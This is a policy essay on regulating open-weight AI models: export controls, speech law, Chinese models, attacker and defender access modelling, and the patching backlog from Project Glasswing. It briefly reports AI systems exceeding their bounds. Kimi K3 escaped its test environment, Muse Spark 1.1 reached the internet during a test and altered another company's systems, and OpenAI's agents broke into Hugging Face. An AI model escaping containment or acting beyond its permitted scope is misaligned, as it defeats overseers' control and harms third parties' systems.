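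Moonshot has published no small versions of Kimi K3, but it can't prevent other people from making them. Someone who has the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows and train a smaller model on them, and there is no provider to notice and ban the account. The small model will be weaker than the original, and how much of a dangerous skill it retains probably depends on the skill. Factual knowledge about one subject may fit into a small model more easily than the ability to carry out a long attack.

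### What people gain from open weights

People who run a model themselves don't have to send their data to another company. A hospital can analyse patient records this way, and a law firm can search its clients' documents. The model also stays the same until its user decides to change it. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, values local models because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly alter them. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of a government order.

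Independent researchers gain even more, because they can examine a model's internal processing, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking its developer. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without depending on Z.ai.

Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language, a profession or a local need that its developer ignored. This benefit is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They also cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. But evidence about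 software that runs on any laptop may not apply to models that need a data centre. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that direct studies of open-weight models are scarce.

Publishing weights reduces dependence on a few AI developers, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of Kimi K3's output, which Kuaidao Qingyi estimates is about a third of the price of a comparable closed model. But some of the dependence moves to the companies that own the chips, which Zhang Fengjing considers the real beneficiaries. Two of these companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, were among the first to sign an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models too early. By 28 July, 133 organisations had signed, but Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had not. Both sides have money at stake, which is a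 reason to judge their arguments separately from their motives.

Most of these benefits, such as translation and tutoring, don't require a model that can build exploits or design pathogens. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that its risks were manageable, and would withhold or restrict a model that posed a credible threat of misuse.

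Defenders sometimes need dangerous skills, though. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after hosted models refused to help. GLM-5.2 was useful to them because it had knowledge of hacking and complied with their requests, the same compliance that SaferAI criticised. Trusted-access programmes could meet some of this need, but only for defenders who have enrolled before an attack begins. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving the weights of the most dangerous models only to verified users. That would let defenders run and adapt a model privately, but a single leaked copy would make it available to everyone else.

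## What the law can reach once weights are public

A government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but it can still regulate the companies that store the file, rent out hardware to run it or build products on it. It can also try to stop the developer from publishing the file in the first place. The United States once tried to control encryption software in a similar way but largely gave up.

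### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954 the US government classified it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, which made exporting it without approval a federal crime. By the early 1990s banks and online businesses needed encryption, and academics had published strong methods of their own.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached users abroad despite export controls. Customs officials investigated him for about three years, but prosecutors brought no charges. The controls applied to software on a disk but not to the same code printed in a book, so PGP's supporters printed its source code (the program as people write and read it), took the books to Europe and scanned the pages into a computer.

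Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A few months later another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that source code is protected speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. The courts put pressure on the government but never struck the controls down nationwide.

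The controls did affect companies. To sell software abroad, American firms generally had to limit its keys to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A 128-bit key allows about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke a message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 university computers. So for several years, many ordinary users outside the United States had encryption that an intelligence agency could easily break, while a careful criminal could use PGP. The weak settings also stayed in web software long after the controls ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites to use them.

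That is a discouraging precedent for preventing catastrophes, since the controls worked best on people who posed no threat. But PGP, the encryption software, ran on a home computer, while a model as large as Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips, which most people have to rent or buy from a company that some government can regulate. This doesn't apply to every model, because some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

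Models also go out of date faster than encryption programs. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries using Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A government that can stop the next release can therefore keep new capabilities from spreading, even though it can no longer control the old ones.

### How export law treats published weights

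The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department lists items that need a licence, and American items not on the list are still subject to rules about who receives them and for what purpose. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean thinks the department has imposed so few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. Two of these considerations would weigh against controlling weights that Chinese companies already match, because another country has already developed the technology and the control would do little to limit its spread.

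US export rules mostly don't cover published software. Software counts as published once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. An American developer can therefore post model weights publicly without a licence, even if sending the same weights privately to a blacklisted company would require one. The rules do cover some published software, including certain encryption software, so the Commerce Department could in principle extend them to dangerous models.

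The US Commerce Department exempted published weights from its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reason, that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

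Under the exemption, a company would have needed a licence to send a powerful model to one foreign customer, but not to release it to everyone. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* partly attributes the exemption to the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill that covered open models and that the governor vetoed in 2024. The article argues that export controls on open models would work poorly. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open release, and foreign buyers could still use intermediaries. The controls would also do little about misuse by Americans. The article proposes instead that developers assess each model and restrict those that could help design a bioweapon to vetted researchers.

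### Where the law can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and holds that the firms that provide access to models are better placed to deal with misuse. A government could act at five main points.

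The first target for regulation is the developer, before release. A government could require safety tests, require a licence to publish the weights, or forbid publication. This is the only point at which an order can keep the weights from becoming public. But the order applies only in the country that issues it, so the United States can't use it against Moonshot or Z.ai. An American developer could also move abroad, and an employee could leak the weights.

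Once a model's weights are public, a government could order sites such as Hugging Face to remove them. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file, but compressing or retraining a model changes the file, so someone would have to keep looking for altered versions. Users could also download the weights from a foreign site or share the files directly with one another.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks such a ban would still be worth having. He notes that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws, and he expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. The comparison with guns is weak because guns, unlike model weights, can't be copied for free. Ordinary companies are also not the most likely to attempt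 a mass-casualty attack.

Cloud companies are a more promising target for regulation of the largest models, since few attackers own enough chips to run one. A government could forbid these companies to offer a particular model, or make them identify customers who rent many chips. But customers who rent bare machines choose what to load on them, and the cloud company may not know which model is running. The Commerce Department once proposed reporting rules for cloud services, but they never took effect. Existing export rules don't help much. According to Harvard Law Review, they treat cloud computing as a service and don't count "potential access" to a technology as releasing it. An attacker could also rent from a cloud company abroad.

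Kimi K3's licence gives the US government a less obvious way to influence hosting companies. Sharma notes that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the government forbade Americans to deal with Moonshot, those businesses could not get that agreement, and they would risk a claim for breach of the licence by hosting the model. This would not affect someone who runs the model privately.

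Most businesses would obey an order to stop using a model because they have contracts and reputations to lose, but criminals would not. It can also be hard to tell whether a product uses a banned model if the product's maker has modified and renamed the model. Governments can also restrict chips, which affects every large model, whoever developed it, but not small models or people who already have enough chips.

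Suppose a government bans a model after its weights are published, and the ban stops 99% of legitimate use but only half of the attacks, because attackers try harder to get the model. The ban's targetedness ratio, Anderljung and Hazell's term for the share of misuse prevented divided by the share of legitimate use prevented, is about 0.5. With the value ratio of 10 from the earlier catastrophic example, the ban still removes about five times as much harm as benefit (10 × 0.5). With the value ratio of 0.0001 from the example of modest harm, it does far more damage than good. Half of the attacks go ahead even in the catastrophic case, so a ban after publication may be justified and still not prevent the disaster.

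### The dispute over Chinese open models

In 2026 American officials considered several of these measures against Chinese companies. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. Stan (2026) reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

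The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) relays an Axios report that officials were considering procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Sharma describes another proposal, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. On 24 July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But by mid-October it had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight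 Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

These measures would have had quite different effects. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company. It doesn't forbid Americans to download weights that the company has already published, so ChinaTechNews.com overstates its reach in writing that a listing would effectively block American access to a company's technology. Treasury sanctions can ban nearly all dealings with a company, but the law behind most of them exempts "informational materials", an exemption judges relied on in 2020 to block an attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody knows whether this exemption covers weights. Senator Josh Hawley's proposed law would avoid that uncertainty by expressly banning imports of AI models from China and exports to it.

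By September, the July open letter against restricting open-weight models had more than 230 signatories, including Meta. A ban would disrupt many American developers. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most companies do, so the figure may overstate how much American businesses depend on these models.

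Supporters of restrictions argue that waiting would make that dependence more expensive to undo. Seven senators cited the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for this, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Sharma considers this a poor guide to model weights, because a company can switch models much more easily than it can replace a radio mast, and a government can't remove every copy of a file. But she thinks dependence could build up in the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around a model.

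So far, the United States has mainly restricted what its own government may use. Sharma reports that the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a similar order to civilian agencies, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products that use its models. They can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

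DHS used a 2018 law on government supply chains to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Under that law, an interagency council assesses a supplier and recommends action, and then the head of national intelligence, DHS or the Pentagon issues an order covering the agencies they are responsible for, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*. Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the order also applies to government contractors and their subcontractors. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that private use remains legal and that products built on DeepSeek's models will be hard to track.

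The order has little to do with catastrophic misuse. DHS was mainly worried that federal employees would send sensitive information to servers in China, where the government has broad legal power to access it. That is a sensible reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but not to stop an agency from running the weights on its own computers. DHS also said the models might contain malware or other security flaws, which could matter in either case. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

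### The pre-release review

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The administration has disclosed little about how the review works. MacCarthy wrote in August that the review "apparently" excludes both Chinese and American open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese models.

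If MacCarthy is right, the government examines closed models, which a company could withdraw, but skips open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 would face.

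Testing an open model's safeguards could be useful even though users can remove them, which is the usual objection. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This understates the difference between open and closed models, because the host of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning request and monitor the result. His better argument is the case of Kimi K3, which researchers found had escaped its test environment. Not everyone who downloads a model will remove its safeguards, and a review could reduce accidents among those who leave them in place. It could also measure what the model can do without them, which matters more for deliberate misuse.

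A review is only useful if the government can act on a bad result. It could ask Meta to keep the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 private, but a Chinese company can publish without asking. MacCarthy would therefore require companies to comply with American safety rules in order to sell in the United States, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with Beijing. This might persuade a company that wants American customers.

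### Whether weights are protected speech

Any American law that stopped a developer from publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech, and that a prior restraint on publishing it would face strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means that would work. There is a reasonable case for treating weights the same way, because researchers learn how a model works by studying its weights, so publishing them can communicate a scientific result.

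But weights are less like speech than source code is. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, which was central to Bernstein's victory in 1999, and even that panel wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." A training process sets the weights, nobody can read billions of them as they would read a program, and most people download them to run the model. The courts have also been less consistent than *The Open Weight Paradox* suggests. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Courts apply a milder test to such restrictions, which must serve an important interest and burden speech no more than necessary. A court could well treat weights the same way.

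If a court treated a ban on publishing weights as a classic prior restraint, the government would find the ban much harder to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked in his opinion whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government could easily show that publishing weights is irreversible, but it would be harder to show that the damage was certain and direct. Someone would still have to choose to misuse the model and then succeed at everything else an attack requires.

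The evidence would have to concern a particular model. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss added little to the biological help that existing open models gave, and the government would surely have lost a case based on those results. It would have a far stronger case against a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen when no available model could. As a matter of policy, the essay *Responsibility follows control* supports a similar standard, blocking a release only on extraordinary evidence and only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

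A licensing system would need fair procedures as well. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove their case. Officials also need clear standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. For AI models, this would mean defining dangerous capabilities in advance and finishing tests by a fixed deadline. A quick decision may be difficult because current tests can miss so much.

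A Chinese company that releases a model from abroad can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In January 2025 the Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a law that penalised app stores and hosting companies for distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. That decision would help the government defend a law making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But the Court relied on the danger that TikTok would pass Americans' data to China, and a model running on an American computer doesn't have to send any data there.

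Even a government that wins in court may not keep information secret. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. An order against an American AI developer could become pointless in the same way if a foreign company published a comparable model.

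## Whether a restriction delays attackers or defenders

Once a foreign company publishes a comparable model, a restriction can no longer keep the capability from attackers. It may still have helped if defenders used the delay to prepare. But withholding a model usually keeps it from most defenders too, and if attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, the restriction gives attackers a head start.

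### The adaptation buffer

As an alternative to lasting nonproliferation, Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

In cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to teach critical infrastructure operators about AI-driven attacks and help them change their practices. Companies could build the best models' new abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get them. Governments could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In biosecurity, governments could screen people who order synthetic DNA more strictly, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. They could also invest in vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and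 in ways to produce them quickly.

Toner offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is an expert in neither field. Many of them need no AI, so defenders can start without access to the restricted model. Some may take six months or less, such as buying masks or adding a detection tool to a security product, but researchers have been looking for a universal flu vaccine for decades.

Toner suggested lengthening the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while and by recognising the danger earlier, through better forecasts and trials that measure how much a model helps people with weapons-related tasks. When she wrote, OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun.

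Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Infrastructure operators might be unable to change their practices in time, or several new threats might arrive at once.

### Which side finds a substitute first

The delay a restriction creates helps defenders only if they gain more from it than attackers do. Commey models sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminal groups, and defenders spread across many organisations. When a developer withholds an AI model, both groups look for an adequate substitute. Attackers find one at rate λS and defenders at rate λD.

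If a group obtains a substitute at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 for attackers and λD at 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, an attacker with a rate of 0.6 from foreign releases, 0.2 from theft and 0.15 from distillation would have a total rate of 0.95.

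Commey then measures how much access each group gets, counting later access for less. Someone who finds a substitute after T years keeps it from then on, and with a discount rate of ρ that access is worth e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ. Averaging over all possible waiting times gives

discounted access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

The baseline discount rate is 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. The results are:

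- Attackers: 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09 discounted years
- Defenders: 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90 discounted years

The restriction therefore gives attackers an average advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. With the baseline rates, a defender would still find a substitute before an attacker about 42% of the time. Discounted access always rises with λ, so attackers have the average advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD, whatever the discount rate.

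The weakest assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Commey acknowledges that this rules out shared shocks, and an open-weight release is one. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both groups could download it on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the two groups will find them at similar rates, and it will matter more which side puts the new model to use first.

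### Whether defenders can deploy in time

A defender-first release gives selected defenders a model before the public gets it. But having the model protects nobody until they have used it, for instance by finding a flaw, writing a patch (a correction to the software) and installing it. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a rate μ. The head start succeeds if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends after τ years:

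chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The table applies the formula to different cases, with each rate converted into an average time.

| Defenders deploy in (μ) | Attackers find a substitute in (λS) | Window | Chance of success |
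|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (2.5) | 13 months (0.95) | 6 months | 60% |
| 5 months (2.5) | 13 months (0.95) | 1 year | 70% |
| 2 years (0.5) | 3 months (4) | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years (0.5) | 3 months (4) | 2 years | 11% |
| 1 year (1) | 3 months (4) | 1 year | 20% |
| 2 years (0.5) | 5 years (0.2) | 1 year | 36% |
| 2 years (0.5) | 5 years (0.2) | 5 years | 69% |

When attackers are quick and defenders slow, making a restriction last twice as long barely helps, because attackers have usually found a substitute long before it ends. But if defenders deploy twice as fast, their chance of success nearly doubles. Hacking in 2026 looks more like this case.

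The last two rows show a case where a long window does help. Biological defences can take years to build, and if the attackers of most concern are small groups with few substitutes, a five-year window succeeds about twice as often as a one-year window. However, nobody has measured how fast such groups would find a substitute, and the release of a single open-weight model with strong biological skills could give them one immediately.

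### Why faster attackers don't settle the case for release

With the baseline rates in Commey's model, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute for the AI model within a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the AI model raises both chances to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. Defenders gain more from release on this comparison, but Commey's model does not on its own show that publishing is the right response when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders.

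But this leaves out opportunistic attackers, who can't steal a model or train one. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI could give small, nonexpert groups abilities that once belonged to militaries. If these attackers have no substitute, release adds the full 100 points for them. If the three groups are equally important, and a given capability does as much harm in an attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's, release adds 139 points of harm and 50 of protection. Defenders would have to be about 2.8 times as effective with the model as attackers to make up the difference.

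Because nobody can recall published weights, Commey also adds a one-time penalty to policies that release them. The comparison also changes if the model is more useful for attack than for defence, or if defenders are faster than attackers. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders. At the other extreme, a hostile state may already have an equally good model. Withholding the model then does nothing to that state and deprives defenders of a useful tool, so only the danger from other attackers or a rare disaster could justify it.

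Commey compared four policies on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Each policy came out best for some of them:

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow substitution by attackers | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | Fairly high opportunistic misuse | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse | 43.6% |
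| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very low opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins 7.7% of combinations when the input ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide.

The baseline also assumes that safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That seems optimistic when anyone can download one of the thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. A lower figure would make open weights with safeguards look worse.

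The amount of opportunistic misuse affects the results more than how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter for substitution to 12.9% in the fastest. A government deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore want to know how many people would misuse it only if it were easy to get, but nobody has a good estimate.

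### Mythos Preview and the patching backlog

The limited release of Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt to give defenders access to a model before attackers. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, when Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also committed $100 million to help them. Just Security points out that no regulator could have required any of this, so the defenders' head start depended on one company's choice.

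Some partners used the time to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers, were much slower. By the same date, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them.

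Later figures bear this out. Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on open-source security, recorded the totals on Anthropic's public dashboard in May. On the dashboard itself, Anthropic (2026) gives totals for 2 November. Both sets cover flaws of every severity that Claude models found in open-source software:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
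| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Projects fixed about three flaws a day over this period, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. At that rate of fixing, projects would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Many more reports could follow, because Claude models had produced almost 38,000 possible findings and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94%.

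The recency of Anthropic's reports no longer explains much of the low number of patches, though it was a reasonable explanation in May, when most of the reports were new. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic may not know of every patch and because it later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

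These figures give rough estimates of the rates in Commey's formula. Fasano and colleagues found that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's arrived five months after it, which would make λS about 2.4 a year. If 39% of the flaws reported by May had patches by November, μ is about 1.1 a year. With a one-year window, these rates give about a 30% chance of patching a given open-source flaw in time. One model's arrival can't establish a rate, though, and the dashboard may undercount patches. But it also counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

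In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without the details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This makes it hard to invent or rewrite a finding afterwards, but outsiders still can't judge flaws whose details remain secret.

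### Who got the head start

Project Glasswing mostly helped organisations with their own security staff. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had reached about 200. Others also benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, but only if they install the update, which a town's water company would still have to do.

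Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published a model with similar abilities about three months after that forecast. By then, Anthropic had also released Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after the launch of Project Glasswing. Defenders outside the programme could use it, but its classifiers limited its help with cybersecurity.

Patching can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A defender-first programme that produces thousands of patches therefore also gives attackers clues about the flaws being fixed, and organisations that update slowly may end up in more danger than before.

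Defenders can lose even a short head start if word of a flaw gets out. In October, several groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the people who knew about the flaws planned to distribute a fix before announcing them. Dan Lorenc's team learned that a PHP problem was coming and found the flaw independently the same night. The secrecy broke down more than six hours early, after Lorenc decided to ship repaired versions ahead of schedule. A capable attacker who heard the same rumour might have found the flaw too.

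By autumn the number of flaws had become a problem in itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #84* that some experts called October "Black October" because of its run of serious flaws and attacks. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos had found. In one week, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and others, apparently partly because organisations were rushing to patch.

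Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, so a rise in disclosed flaws doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm. Nathan Lambert, who has long supported open models, thinks AI's cyber risks started to materialise in the autumn, but in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) he also takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Attackers are also making progress. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen them use a framework of several AI agents to turn flaws into working attacks.

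Project Glasswing probably prevented some attacks on the software its partners fixed, but it is much less clear whether the delay reduced attacks overall. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, and nobody can observe how many they would have exploited if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Gold Eagle

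If flaws are easy to find and hard to fix, a government may help most during the buffer by speeding up repairs. In July the US government announced a programme for this called Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) describes as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. An executive order of 2 June established it, and the Treasury, the Department of War and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, take part.

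A clearinghouse can save work when many organisations scan the same software with similar models. Anthropic found duplicates even among its own reports, and companies that don't share their findings presumably produce many more. In August CISA launched a Gold Eagle tool to identify duplicates and help check whether reports are valid (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). A volunteer with 50 reports could also use a good ranking to decide which three to deal with first.

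Gold Eagle doesn't write patches, though, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the government had not explained how it would protect the data, and a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence agency.

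Companies may also be reluctant to report vulnerabilities. A bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by telling Gold Eagle about them, according to a cybersecurity lawyer interviewed for *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). Legal protection for those who report in good faith would reduce that risk, but it could also shield a bank that knew about a flaw and did nothing.

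Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The launch announcement gave no figures for faster repairs or prevented attacks, so nobody can tell how much Gold Eagle has raised μ, the rate at which defenders turn access into protection.

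### Hugging Face's responders

A restriction can also slow defenders during an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose security team then had to work out from more than 17,000 recorded events what the intruders had done. The team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

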